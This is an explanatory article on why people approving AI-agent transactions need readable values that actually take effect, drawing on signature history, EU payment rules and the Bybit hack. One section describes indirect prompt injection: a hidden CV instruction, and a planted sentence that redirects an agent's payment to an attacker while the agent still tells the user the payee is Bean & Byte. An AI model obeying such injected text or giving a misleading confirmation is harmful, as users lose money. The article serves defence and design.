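# Confirming readable values instead of opaque cryptographic data when an AI agent handles a transaction

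## What does it mean to confirm readable values?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as sending email, editing files, booking travel and spending money. Many agents pause before an action that would be hard to undo and ask a person to approve it. Some approval screens show a payee, an amount and a date, while others show a long string of letters and digits that only software can interpret. Security engineers have argued since well before AI agents that approving the unreadable string is worth little, even when the cryptography behind it is sound.

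### One purchase in three versions

Suppose a person tells an agent to pay a coffee shop called Bean & Byte at most 25 dollars by Friday. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a purchase like this one, in which the agent pays on a blockchain named Base with USDC, a digital token that stands for one dollar. The person's wallet, the program or device that holds their signing key, has to sign the payment before the network will accept it.

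The purchase then exists in three versions.

| | The person reads | The wallet signs | The network carries out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Bean & Byte | an address of 40 hexadecimal digits | a transfer to that address |
| Amount | at most 25 dollars | 25000000 | 22000000 |
| Time | by Friday | 1797033599 | Wednesday afternoon |

The unfamiliar numbers are ordinary conversions. One USDC is a million base units, so 25 dollars becomes 25000000. The expiry time is a count of seconds since the start of 1970, and here it is the end of Friday 11 December 2026 in universal time. A card payment has the same three versions, but the amount would probably appear as 2500 cents and the payee as a merchant identifier.

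For the approval to be informed, all three versions have to agree, though they need not be identical. The person's approval covers a charge of 22 dollars on Wednesday but not a charge of 22 dollars to somebody else. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sorts the failures of approval into the same three places: what the system shows, what the device signs and what the software executes afterwards. In the coffee case, the screen could name Bean & Byte while the data contain a thief's address. The wallet could sign a different request from the one on the screen, or a program could change the amount after the person has pressed the button. Comparing only two of the versions is not enough, because the third could still differ.

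### Hashes, signatures, tokens and tool calls

A hash function turns data of any length into a fixed-length value called a hash or digest. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which sets the rules for US federal agencies, such a function is expected to be one-way, meaning nobody can feasibly work back from a digest to an input, and collision-resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest. Even a small change to the input changes the digest. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

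A digital signature is a value that software computes from some data and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and a successful check shows that the holder of the private key signed the data and that nobody has altered it since. In most of the methods that NIST approves, the software first hashes the message and then signs the resulting digest, a string in which a person can't read the payee, amount or date.

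Encoded tokens look just as forbidding but work differently. A JSON Web Token packs a set of named fields into one compact string that can travel in a web address. In the example that Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, give, the part that carries the content begins `eyJpc3MiOiJqb2Ui`. Decoded, those sixteen characters are `{"iss":"joe"`, which names the issuer of the token as "joe". The fields after it are an expiry time, 1300819380, and a flag called `is_root` with the value true. Decoding them takes no key and no permission, since the encoding only rewrites the text in a safe alphabet. (A token can also be encrypted, and then a key is necessary.)

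A tool call is a structured request from a language model for the software around it to do something. Kodathala and colleagues describe it as a tool, its arguments and a context. For the coffee purchase, the tool is a payment function, the arguments are the payee, the maximum and the deadline, and the context records the account holder, session and time. The model writes the request and other software executes it, so an approval step can be placed between the two.

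### What a valid signature proves

Schneier (2000) argued in *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures* that the word "signature" misleads people about what a digital signature proves. A judge who sees a paper document signed by Alice has reason to believe that she held it and read it. A digital signature shows only that Alice's private key was present in a computer when the computer did the calculation. "I am not signing anything; my computer is," Schneier wrote. A rogue program could display one message and sign another. Locking the key inside a secure module would not prevent this, because the module still depends on the untrusted computer for its input and output.

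If the wallet signs a payment to a thief's address, the signature still verifies, because the right key signed the data and the data arrived unaltered. Those are the only two things a signature assures. Verification cannot detect that the person thought they were buying coffee. The signature would also verify if the data were accurate and the person had pressed the button without looking.

For this reason, Kodathala and colleagues distinguish the claim that the user's device signed a particular digest from the claim that the user saw the action behind it. A third party with the public key can confirm the first, but to conclude the second, they must also assume that the code that drew the screen displayed the action accurately. Even then, the user may have seen a value without understanding what it stood for. Schneier acknowledged that none of this matters much when the sums are small or the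 parties know each other well enough to sort out a dispute. Often neither condition holds when an agent has access to a bank account.

### Four ways for data to be unreadable

A decoder works only on data that is opaque because it is encoded, like the JSON Web Token above. Such data still contains all the original information, so a program can restore it exactly. People tend to call all of this material "opaque" and expect a decoder to work on the rest of it too.

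Hashed data cannot be restored from its digest, because the digest does not contain it. A program can check a digest only if it already has the original, which it displays and hashes again to see whether the results match. Someone can test a guess about the input in the same way, but nobody can read the payee's name from the digest. An approver who sees only a digest therefore cannot compare the transaction with the coffee order. This was once normal on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs called smart contracts. *EIP 712*, a proposal by Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans for signing structured data, describes signed messages as reaching the user as "an opaque hex string" with little context. It calls signing a solved problem for mere strings of bytes, but difficulties arise when the messages mean something to people.

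A request written in plain words can also be too long for anyone to read before pressing a button. It might have fifty fields, one of which names a second recipient. Decoding can make this worse by turning one line of gibberish into a page of readable detail. The solution is to show only some of the fields, but somebody has to decide which to leave out. Even a single value can be too long. Few people compare all 40 digits of an address, and You and colleagues include a case in which a dishonest merchant substitutes a look-alike.

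A value can be decoded and shortened and still be opaque because its meaning is unfamiliar. The number 25000000 is 25 dollars if it counts USDC base units, but 250,000 dollars if it counts cents. Ethereum's *ERC 7730*, a proposed format for display instructions, notes that the name of a contract function is usually a developer's name that conveys no clear intent to a user, and that an integer might be a percentage or a date. The `exp` field in the token is similarly opaque, since hardly anyone can tell that 1300819380 is an evening in March 2011. To make such values readable, software needs knowledge that the data do not contain, such as how many decimals a token has or which shop owns an address. You and colleagues therefore require trusted registries for payee addresses, assets and decimals. If a registry is wrong, the screen will show readable but incorrect information.

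A signing request can be decoded and still be hard to read for several reasons at once. *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, lists what a person needs to know before signing a blockchain transaction: the exact amount, the destination, the type of operation and any attached risks, such as permission for someone else to spend the funds. Wallet makers call signing without these details blind signing. A person who does it is in effect trusting their computer to have sent a legitimate request to the signing device.

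### What an agent changes

All of this was true before agents existed, but in an ordinary online purchase the buyer has a good deal of protection that no one had to design. They picked the coffee, saw the price on the shop's own page and typed in the card number. The confirmation screen repeats what they already know, so they have a fair chance of noticing a discrepancy. AP2 notes, in its case for a new protocol, that existing payment systems assume a person is dealing directly with a trusted interface.

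When an agent handles a purchase, it chooses the shop and the item, prepares the data for signing, and often writes the question that the person answers. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by agents, lets the agent assemble the contents of the authorisation but requires it to pass them to a separate screen, run by deterministic code, for approval. Many simpler designs have no such screen. The agent writes "Shall I pay Bean & Byte 25 dollars?" in the chat, and the person who types yes approves a description of a tool call without seeing the call itself.

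That description can be wrong because the agent has made a mistake. AP2 warns that an agent may misread the user's request or invent details of a product. An agent might pick a different shop with a similar name, or take Friday as the delivery date when the user meant the last day to pay. The agent's question is then a poor check on the error, because it is based on the same misreading as the payment.

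It can also be wrong because someone has interfered. In a prompt injection attack, a language model processes text that contains instructions and follows them as though they came from its user or developer. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's software to approve the application. This is an *indirect* prompt injection because the applicant never touches the software directly. In the coffee purchase, an attacker could place an invisible sentence on a review page giving a false new payment address for Bean & Byte. The agent then prepares a payment to the attacker, but its question to the person still names Bean & Byte.

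Software makers have largely dealt with SQL injection, a similar but older attack on databases, by separating commands from data. David C doubts that the same remedy exists for prompt injection. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and has no built-in division between instructions and material to read, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable. The resulting advice is to put deterministic limits on what the system can do and worry less about filtering every malicious instruction out of the text it reads.

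It is less certain how often this happens in practice. Google's security staff searched monthly archives of the public web, each with two to three billion pages, for known patterns of injected instructions (*AI threats in the wild*, 2026). Much of what they found was pranks, attempts to get better placement in AI answers, and notices telling agents to go away. Malicious instructions grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but few were sophisticated. The archive omits most social media, and a search for known phrases will miss unusual ones, so the true number is probably higher. These figures show that people are attempting such attacks, but they are weak evidence of heavy losses.

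The frequency doesn't matter much to the person at the approval screen. An agent that works correctly, one that has misread the request and one that an attacker has hijacked can all produce the same sentence about Bean & Byte, so the person can't tell which agent produced it by reading it more carefully.

### The principle

Before an agent carries out a consequential action, the person should confirm values they can read and compare with what they want, and those same values should take effect.

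Confirming readable values requires the values to be both readable and effective, meaning that they determine what gets paid. A system can meet either requirement without the other. For example, a chat window might show "Bean & Byte, 25 dollars, by Friday" in text the agent wrote, while the tool call holds another address. The person can read every value, but none of them governs the payment. A wallet might instead show only a digest, sign exactly that digest, and submit a payment that matches it to the last byte. The cryptography is correct, but the money may still go to a thief because the person had no way to notice. To meet both requirements, trusted software has to produce the text on the screen from the data the wallet will sign, and whatever executes the payment has to refuse anything that doesn't match that data.

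Which values the screen should show depends on the action. For a coffee purchase, the payee, maximum amount and deadline are enough. For an email, the screen needs to show every recipient, including anyone blind-copied, and for a deletion, the names of the files. A reasonable test for including a value is whether the person would have refused the action if they had seen that value was wrong.

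## How did signatures and bank payments come to require a readable display?

The demand that signers see what they sign dates from the first efforts to give digital signatures legal force. Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen gave it a name in a 1998 article, *WYSIWYS? What you see is what you sign?* According to EncycloReader, the term came from their work on legally binding signatures for projects across Europe. Landrock founded Cryptomathic, which sells signing software, and Pedersen was its chief technology officer. Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* defines the term as the ability to show that the text on the signer's screen is authentic and can be signed only if nobody has tampered with it.

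### Signed documents that change

A digital signature covers a file, but the person signing approves what the file displays on their screen. Kain, Smith and Asokan (2002) asked in *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents* whether one signed file could look different to different readers. In their example, an employee submits an expense form that shows small sums to the manager who signs it and large sums to the clerk who issues the cheque. The signature is valid both times because the file is the same.

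They built such files in several common formats. A Word document had a conditional field that read "I did not have" up to the 15th of the month and "I did have" from the 16th. It needed no macros, and the file itself didn't appear to change. In a PDF, a short script changed a number depending on the date. An HTML email displayed its text as an image stored on the sender's server, so the sender could replace the image after the recipient had signed. Some signing products resisted these attacks, but many accepted the files as validly signed.

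Font substitution can change what a signed document appears to say, without a script. In *Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures*, Alsaid and Mitchell report a 2002 result by Jøsang and colleagues, who used it to give one document different meanings on different computers. A font matches character codes to shapes, and the signature covers only the codes.

Alsaid and Mitchell also reviewed remedies that others had proposed. Disabling active content makes some documents useless. A signing program that could interpret every format would need specifications that software companies keep secret and change with each release. One commercial product printed the document to an image, showed the image to the signer and then signed the image. This worked, but it made files larger and reduced flexibility. Alsaid and Mitchell proposed having the program that created the document produce a static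 version for signing, but malicious code could still alter the document after the person viewed it and before the software signed it.

Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS*, concluded that signing on a general-purpose computer is in principle untrustworthy, because it is extremely difficult to establish that nothing has interfered with the machine. Their method works directly only for plain ASCII text, and more elaborate formatting would need a specially defined layout language. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, went further and called the slogan "what you see is what you sign" "intrinsically wrong", because signers see only one possible representation of the bits they sign.

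That objection is correct, but it can be answered if everyone agrees on how to turn the bits into text. Scheibelhofer's *What You See Is What You Sign* uses signed stylesheets to do this for XML, a format that keeps data separate from the stylesheet that lays them out. A payment is much easier to handle than a contract or a spreadsheet because its amount and payee fit in a line of plain text.

### The EU rule for signing devices

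Austria's signature law was early to address the problem of changing documents. According to Kain and colleagues, it allowed only data formats with a published specification and excluded "dynamic changes" and "invisibilities".

The rule that now applies across the EU is weaker. Annex II of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), usually called eIDAS, covers qualified signature creation devices, the certified hardware used to make electronic signatures that EU law treats as equal to handwritten ones. Such a device "shall not alter the data to be signed" and must not prevent the data from being presented to the signatory before signing. The EU has since amended the annex, but the text that Better Regulation publishes keeps this rule word for word.

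Both halves of the rule are prohibitions, so the device may not prevent the data from being displayed, but it doesn't have to display them itself. The rule also doesn't require the data to be intelligible. A smart card with no screen can comply if the computer it is plugged into shows the document. The signer then relies on that computer, which Josang and Alfayyadh considered untrustworthy. Article 26 separately requires that any later change to the signed data be detectable. Neither provision would cover the Word document with the conditional field, because the document's data never change.

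### Dynamic linking, step by step

Payment law went further than signature law by specifying which values the person must know about. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets technical standards for what the EU calls strong customer authentication, and its Article 5 contains the dynamic linking rule. Suppose a customer orders €45 of coffee from Bean & Byte's website and pays from a bank account.

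1. The bank makes the customer aware of the amount and the payee, for example by showing "45.00 euros to Bean & Byte" in its app.
2. The customer authenticates with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know, such as a PIN; something they possess, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. This produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once.
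3. The code has to be specific to the 45 euros and to Bean & Byte.
4. Before paying, the bank checks that the code corresponds to the original amount and payee. If either has changed, the code is invalid.

The regulation does not specify a method. A simple one is `code = MAC(key, amount, payee, nonce)`. The MAC (message authentication code) is a short value that only a holder of the secret key can compute, and the nonce is a number used for only one payment. If malware changes 45 euros to 450 after the customer has approved, the bank computes a different code and the payment fails.

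This calculation alone would not protect the customer. Malware could change the payee before the code is generated but leave Bean & Byte's name on the screen, and the code would then be valid for a payment to the thief. Article 5 therefore also requires banks to protect the authenticity and integrity of the information displayed to the payer throughout authentication.

The European Banking Authority has read the rest of the article liberally. Some hardware tokens have only a numeric keypad, so customers can't type the letters in an account number. In *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, the authority answered that the code may include a meaningful part of the account number, or none of it, as long as the four requirements hold. It added in *Clarification on where the creation of the authentication code with dynamic linking takes place* that the code need not come from the payer's device.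 A bank could presumably store the approved payment on its server with a random code and cancel the code if the payment changes. This satisfies the rule but leaves no signature for outsiders to check, so everyone, including the customer, has to trust the bank's records of what the customer approved.

When the final amount isn't known in advance, as with a hotel deposit, the code covers the amount the payer has agreed to have blocked. For a batch of payments, it covers the total and all the specified payees. One batch file might contain thousands of account numbers, according to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority. Software can easily tie a code to that many payees, but no one is going to read them.

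Banks may skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to 30 euros, within limits on how many can be made in a row, and for payments to anyone the customer has already put on a trusted list. A 22-euro coffee order could therefore go through without a code. The United Kingdom has kept the linking rule in the same words in the FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*.

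### A code that names no transaction

Many people know a different kind of code, the six digits that an app calculates from a stored secret and the current time. These digits show that whoever typed them had access to the app in the last minute or so. They don't depend on the transaction, so they would be the same for a 45-euro coffee order and a 4,500-euro transfer to a stranger.

An attacker can exploit this without breaking any cryptography. Malware in the customer's browser waits for the coffee order, sends the bank a different transfer and displays the bank's request for a code. The customer, expecting the request, types in the code, and the bank accepts a genuine code for a payment the customer has never seen. Making the code short-lived and single-use doesn't prevent this, because the attacker needs it only once and immediately. Kodathala and colleagues raise the same objection to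 using one-time codes as approvals for AI agents, because a compromised agent can attach the code to any tool call.

The Commission lists one-time passwords among the acceptable components. A text message reading "482913 approves 45.00 euros to Bean & Byte" can meet the rule if the bank accepts that number only for that payment. The protection still depends on the customer reading the whole message rather than just copying the number.

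### Readers with their own screens

All these schemes need a screen that malware can't rewrite. The Commission therefore requires banks to use separated secure execution environments when someone orders and approves a payment on the same phone, and to check that nobody has altered the software.

Banks had an older solution, a card reader with its own display and keypad. With the simplest models, the customer copied a number from the bank's website into the reader and copied the response back, so the numbers were short and meaningless. *Designed to Fail* (2012) examined a reader that connected to the computer by USB. Customers no longer had to retype anything, so messages could be longer and include letters, and the reader showed the details of a transfer before the customer confirmed it. Its manufacturer, Gemalto, called this "Sign What You See". The paper's title refers to a design flaw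 that still let malware on the computer get the card to sign transfers the customer had not approved. A separate screen protects the customer only if the device also requires a physical press of its own button.

Such readers remain lawful in the EU because the regulation favours no particular technology, but they are an extra device to buy and carry. Google's alternative was to put the trusted screen inside the phone people already had. In *Android Protected Confirmation*, the post introducing it, Danisevskis (2018) described the dedicated remote controls for insulin pumps as "secondary, obtrusive, and expensive".

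### Android Protected Confirmation

Google introduced Protected Confirmation with Android 9 in 2018, first on the Pixel 3. When an app asks for a confirmation, a small program takes control of the screen, displays the text and waits for the user. The program runs in a part of the processor that Android can't access. Google intended this to remain secure even if an attacker had taken over the kernel, the core of the operating system.

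Google's developer reference page, *ConfirmationPrompt*, describes the exchange. An app first creates a key that can sign only confirmations, and sends the bank the public half with a certificate proving that the key has this restriction. For each payment, the bank supplies a fresh nonce. If the user approves, the phone returns a block of data containing the displayed text and the nonce, which the app signs with the key and forwards to the bank. The bank checks the signature and the nonce, then checks that the text is what it expected. The page calls this comparison vital, because the text is the only part that the user has approved. Of all the schemes here, this comes closest to a literal "what you see is what you sign", because the signed data include the displayed text.

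The Android Open Source Project's *Protected confirmation implementation* sets strict hardware requirements: the display panel's driver has to run trusted firmware, and the kernel must have no way to fake a button press. Buttons stay inactive for at least a second so that users don't accidentally respond to an unexpected prompt with a tap meant for something else. If the whole message doesn't fit on the screen, the phone cancels the transaction instead of letting the user scroll. Prompts may be unavailable while accessibility services are running, which is a serious limitation for anyone who depends on a screen reader.

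Royal Bank of Canada planned to use Android Protected Confirmation for transfers between people, and Insulet, which makes insulin pumps, demonstrated it for confirming a dose. In April 2023, Google's *Secure mobile payment transactions enabled by Android Protected Confirmation* (2023) announced a pilot with the Swiss bank UBS for customers with Pixel 6 and 7 phones. In January 2024, Ciudad's *Google baraja retirar una protección de Android para las transacciones* (2024), citing the Android analyst Mishaal Rahman, reported that the feature had hardly spread beyond Google's own phones and that Google was considering withdrawing it.

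The engineers gave their reasons in a change to Android's source code, the Android Open Source Project's *Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation*. Each manufacturer had to write and maintain a good deal of screen-drawing code for its own hardware, with no common version to share, and few app developers used the feature. Developers could more easily use keys that the phone unlocks after a fingerprint or PIN, which the engineers conceded are less secure but far more widespread. Such a key shows that the right person touched the phone, but not what that person read.

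The feature's formal status is unclear. *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, a later change that survives in OmniROM, removed the warnings to developers as an "inadvertent partial deprecation". Google's *Android Security Paper 2024* still lists Protected Confirmation, and the developer page, last updated in February 2026, has no retirement notice. However, the revert does not address any of the complaints about cost and adoption, so a bank relying on the feature in 2026 would have to plan for most of its customers not having it.

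### Transaction text on the web

The web came close to having a similar feature. WebAuthn, a standard from the web's main standards body, W3C, lets people log in with a passkey, a private key held by an authenticator such as a phone or a USB security key. Its first version included an optional extension, txAuthSimple, that let a website send a line of text, such as "Pay 45 euros to Bean & Byte", for the authenticator to display before signing.

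The second version left it out. Lundberg (2021) explained that an extension needs support from both the browser and the authenticator, and that representatives of the major browsers had said they had no plans to implement this one. Rusnak (2021) objected that security tokens with screens already existed and suited it perfectly. But those tokens couldn't display the text unless a browser passed it to them, and browser makers had little reason to add support while most security keys had no screen.

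Lindemann (2024), in *Revised txAuthSimple extension*, tried to resolve the deadlock by letting the browser display the text when the authenticator couldn't. The use cases included moving money between accounts and sharing health data with a hospital. Contributors to the W3C discussion *Improved version of extension for Transaction Confirmation* then disagreed over whether the text should be plain or structured. W3C issued the third version of the standard, *Web Authentication* (2026), in August 2026. In ordinary use, a passkey still signs a challenge without displaying it, as Kodathala and colleagues point out, so the user sees whatever the web page shows.

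Companies have filled the gap with their own extensions. Thales, a security firm, has one that derives the passkey's challenge from the transaction, which ties the signature to the right data. The extension leaves the application to display the details, so the customer depends on the application to show them accurately.

For payments, W3C has a separate specification, Secure Payment Confirmation. The browser shows the payee and the amount in a window separate from the merchant's page, and the authenticator then signs data that include those details. An ordinary security key is enough, because the browser displays the details. In 2023 the specification reached the stage at which W3C invites browser makers to implement it, and Chrome already supported it by then. It has lasted better than txAuthSimple because it requires less, but the customer has to trust the browser, and malware that controls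 the browser can still show false details. It also covers only payments, which is why Lindemann wanted the extension back.

### What the payer already knew

In explaining dynamic linking, the Commission refers to "an amount and a payee specified by the payer when initiating the transaction". Article 5 likewise makes the code specific to the payee the payer agreed to at the start. Both wordings assume an ordinary online buyer who, like a patient confirming a dose of insulin, can check the screen against a choice they have just made.

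When an agent does the shopping, the customer may never have heard of Bean & Byte before its name appears on the screen. If the shop is fraudulent, the agent chose it before any authentication code existed. The amount and payee then stay the same from the display to the transfer, so the payment passes every check in Article 5 and the money goes to the fraudster.

The older work on signed documents is closer to the case of an AI agent handling a transaction, because the manager in Kain and colleagues' example approves a form that somebody else has filled in. The manager can ask for the receipts to check it, but the agent's customer has only the instruction they gave, which may have been no more specific than "order some coffee, at most 50 euros".

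## What happens when people approve data they cannot read?

On 21 February 2025, Ben Zhou, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's accounts. Half an hour later the chief financial officer phoned to say that "all of the ethereum is gone", according to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at about 1.5 billion dollars. Zhou and two other executives had signed the transaction themselves, so the thieves did not need Bybit's signing keys.

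### What Bybit's signers saw and signed

Bybit kept reserves in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline, and every two or three weeks it moved some of the funds to a wallet for daily business. Zhou described this transfer, of about 13,000 ether (Ethereum's currency), in a livestream summarised by the Spanish-language news site CriptoNoticias. The cold wallet was a smart contract designed by the company Safe, and it released funds only when three of six authorised people had signed, according to Cyfrin's *Unpacking the $1.4 Billion Bybit Hack*, a lesson for blockchain developers. Zhou was the last to sign the transfer.

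The attack had begun more than two weeks earlier, on 4 February, when the attackers took over a Safe developer's Mac, according to GBHackers (2025), which draws on investigations by the security firms Mandiant and Sygnia. They then got into Safe's cloud storage, and on 19 February they altered a script that Safe's website sends to its users' browsers. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) confirmed that the attackers got in through the developer's machine and said that outside reviewers had found no vulnerability in Safe's contracts or source code. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports Sygnia's finding that the planted code came through Safe and was written specifically for Bybit's signers. Cyfrin had earlier thought it highly probable that the signers' own computers were infected.

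According to the security firm CertiK, Zhou said that the web page's address was genuine and that all the signers saw the correct destination. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that the altered script kept a copy of the intended transaction, sent different data to the signer's wallet, and restored the original details after the person signed. The next signer therefore saw an ordinary transfer too.

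Zhou's key was in a Ledger, a small hardware device with its own screen. By Zhou's account, the Ledger showed a block of code rather than a clear destination, and Zhou looked it over but "not completely in detail". CertiK, however, says Zhou didn't verify the data on the device at all. Rivas and colleagues had to infer what the other signers saw, since it depended on their equipment. Some devices would have listed the fields of the message, and others would have prompted for a blind signature.

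The data that the signers approved differed from the intended transfer in almost every respect:

| | Intended | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | another Bybit wallet | a contract written by the attackers |
| Ether to send | about 13,000 | 0 |
| Type of operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, a "delegatecall" |
| Attached data | none, in a normal ether transfer | an instruction named "transfer" |

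In a delegatecall, a wallet runs another contract's code as if it were the wallet's own, so that code can change the wallet's records. The attackers' "transfer" overwrote the record of which program controls the wallet, replacing that program with their own, without moving any money. They then emptied the wallet, taking 401,347 ether and other tokens.

Cyfrin argues that signers who read the device carefully could have noticed the unfamiliar recipient and the unusual operation type. That is true, but I would not rely much on careful reading as a defence, and neither do Rivas and colleagues, who call the two requests easy to confuse. Bybit had approved a similar delegatecall in January for a legitimate token transfer, so even a signer who knew that "1" meant delegatecall had an innocent explanation for it.

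Decoding more of the data might have made matters worse. The attackers had given their function the same name and parameter types as the standard token transfer function, so a decoder that relied on the name would have shown a transfer. Bybit's wallet already used EIP-712, the Ethereum standard for structured messages, which labels a message's outer fields. But one of those fields held a second, encoded instruction that EIP-712 has no way to decode.

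### Why three signatures gave no more protection than one

CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* notes that many people in the industry had considered cold wallets with several signers among the safest ways to hold cryptocurrency. Requiring several signatures protects against a stolen key or a dishonest employee, but it protects against a false display only if the signers' mistakes are independent.

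Suppose, for illustration, that each of three signers would miss a disguised transaction one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If they all read the same false web page and none can interpret what the device shows, the chance that all three miss it could be close to one in ten. Bybit's signers had separate keys and screens, but only one source of information about what the transaction was for. CriptoNoticias suggests that Zhou may also have relied on the multi-signature process itself, and each additional signer can make such trust more tempting.

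The wallet contract found the signatures valid and carried out the instruction. A different check might have stopped the theft. The script restored the original transaction details after signing, so the signature no longer matched them, but Safe's server apparently accepted the mismatch. Rivas and colleagues found that Safe has since added a test for this. They also suggest that an internal service could have compared the signed transaction with Bybit's own rules before anyone submitted it. Such a service would have read the signed data directly, which none of the three people could do.

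Bybit was the third large victim of this method in about seven months. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) lists the exchange WazirX, which lost $230 million in July 2024, and the lending platform Radiant Capital, which lost $50 million in October. In both cases, malware made the screen differ from the data that people signed. According to The Block, Radiant's signers saw a familiar screen while their Ledger and Trezor devices signed a transfer of ownership. Ledger and Trezor are competing manufacturers, so the weakness was not limited to one product. The WazirX theft gave the industry seven months' warning before Bybit's signers were deceived in the same way.

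### Can people compare cryptographic values by eye?

A person who can't interpret a string might still be able to compare it with a trusted copy. Researchers have tested this mostly with key fingerprints, which are short hashes of the public keys that messaging apps use for encryption. Two people compare fingerprints to check that nobody has substituted a different key. An attacker usually can't produce a key with the same fingerprint but may be able to find one whose fingerprint looks similar, so the experiments measure how often people accept a near match.

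*An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations* (Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues, 2016) tested six ways of writing a cryptographic key's fingerprint as text with 1,047 participants. One was hexadecimal, which uses the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, as blockchain addresses do. The fingerprint carries the same information in every format, but participants detected more attacks when it was written in words than in hexadecimal, because people notice a changed word more easily than a changed digit. They also rated the word formats as more usable.

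In 2017, Tan and colleagues tested pictures as well as text for comparing keys and found that some visual formats worked better than others. People can compare pictures quickly, but they may miss a mismatch if two different keys produce similar pictures.

Longer strings are harder for an attacker to imitate but also harder for a person to check. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* reports an experiment in which 162 people compared numeric fingerprints of different lengths. Participants rarely rejected matching pairs at any length, but as the strings got longer, they made significantly more of the dangerous errors, accepting mismatched pairs. They spent more time on long strings when the two were very similar, so they evidently noticed the difficulty, but the extra time did not prevent these errors.

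The same experiment led to an estimate that an attacker would need about 2<sup>112</sup> computations to match a Signal or WhatsApp fingerprint exactly. A near match would take about 2<sup>97</sup>, some 33,000 times fewer, and would get past a person roughly 40% of the time. That is still far beyond an ordinary criminal, but it means the human comparison, not the hash function, sets the level of security.

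Technical training doesn't seem to be enough either. When Schröder and colleagues asked 28 computer science students to verify a contact's key in Signal, 21 failed, though much of the difficulty was with the procedure rather than the digits.

These experiments probably overestimate how well wallet users check data. Participants in a comparison study know they are supposed to compare, and they have two strings to look at. Someone who signs blind usually has only one string and nothing to compare it with.

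### Addresses that match at both ends

A blockchain address is only partly readable. Anybody can read its 40 characters and compare them with another address, but the characters mean nothing, and wallets often display only the first and last few. According to *There Will Be Spam* (2026), users often rely on just those few to identify a recipient. In *address poisoning*, an attacker creates an address with the same first and last characters as one the victim has paid, then makes it appear in the victim's transaction history. A victim who later copies the recipient's address from that history may copy the attacker's instead.

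In *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025) searched transfers from July 2022 to June 2024 on Ethereum and on Binance Smart Chain, a cheaper network with the same address format. They found 270 million poisoning attempts against 17 million addresses. The 6,633 successful attempts cost victims at least 83.8 million dollars.

| | Ethereum | Binance Smart Chain |
|---|---|---|
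| Attempts | 17.4 million | 252.7 million |
| Payments to attackers | 1,738 | 4,895 |
| Total lost | $79.3 million | $4.5 million |
| Median payment | $2,160 | $85 |

On Ethereum, the attackers succeeded against about one in 900 of the addresses they targeted. Many of the other owners may never have paid the same recipient again, so this rate doesn't show that they checked addresses carefully. The attackers favoured accounts that held more money and made more transfers than average, and they usually attacked within 20 minutes of a genuine payment. One victim sent almost 2 million dollars to a look-alike address and then another 2 million within ten blocks, or about two minutes.

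An attacker can easily imitate the ends of an address, though matching all 40 hexadecimal digits is infeasible. Each digit has 16 possible values, so matching *d* digits of one particular address takes about 16<sup>*d*</sup> attempts on average, or 268 million for seven digits. At the speeds Tsuchiya and colleagues measured, that would take an ordinary server processor about ten minutes and a graphics card about half a second. An attacker who will accept a match with any of a million addresses needs even fewer attempts. On that basis, they estimate that most of the big groups spent about 43 dollars on computing to reach their best matches, of 14 digits.

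Showing a few more digits of an address makes imitating it take more computation, but does not rule out the attack. The largest group produced a separate batch of addresses that matched at least seven digits at the start and six at the end. Tsuchiya and colleagues suspect that the group was targeting websites that display more of the address than wallets do. Across all the attempts, closer matches were not consistently more successful. But when several look-alikes were aimed at the same victim, the victim disproportionately chose the most similar one or the one that had arrived first.

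The search covered only a few tokens worth a dollar each, so it missed the best-known case. In May 2024, somebody who appears to have been careful tried to send 1,155 wrapped bitcoin, worth about 70 million dollars. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the events. The victim first sent 0.05 ether to the right address, possibly as a test. Within minutes, a look-alike address with the same first four and last six digits appeared in the victim's transaction history. About an hour later, the victim sent the full amount to the look-alike. The thief later returned the money, according to a news report cited by Tsuchiya and colleagues.

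Dau and colleagues examined a wider range of tokens on Ethereum, from November 2022 to May 2025, and found 4,209 mistaken payments worth about $166 million. The two studies overlap, so their totals can't be added together.

People also get addresses wrong with no attacker involved. Tsuchiya and colleagues found 681 payments, worth 5.5 million dollars, to addresses that appeared to be mistyped versions of the intended ones, and nobody ever moved the money out of those addresses.

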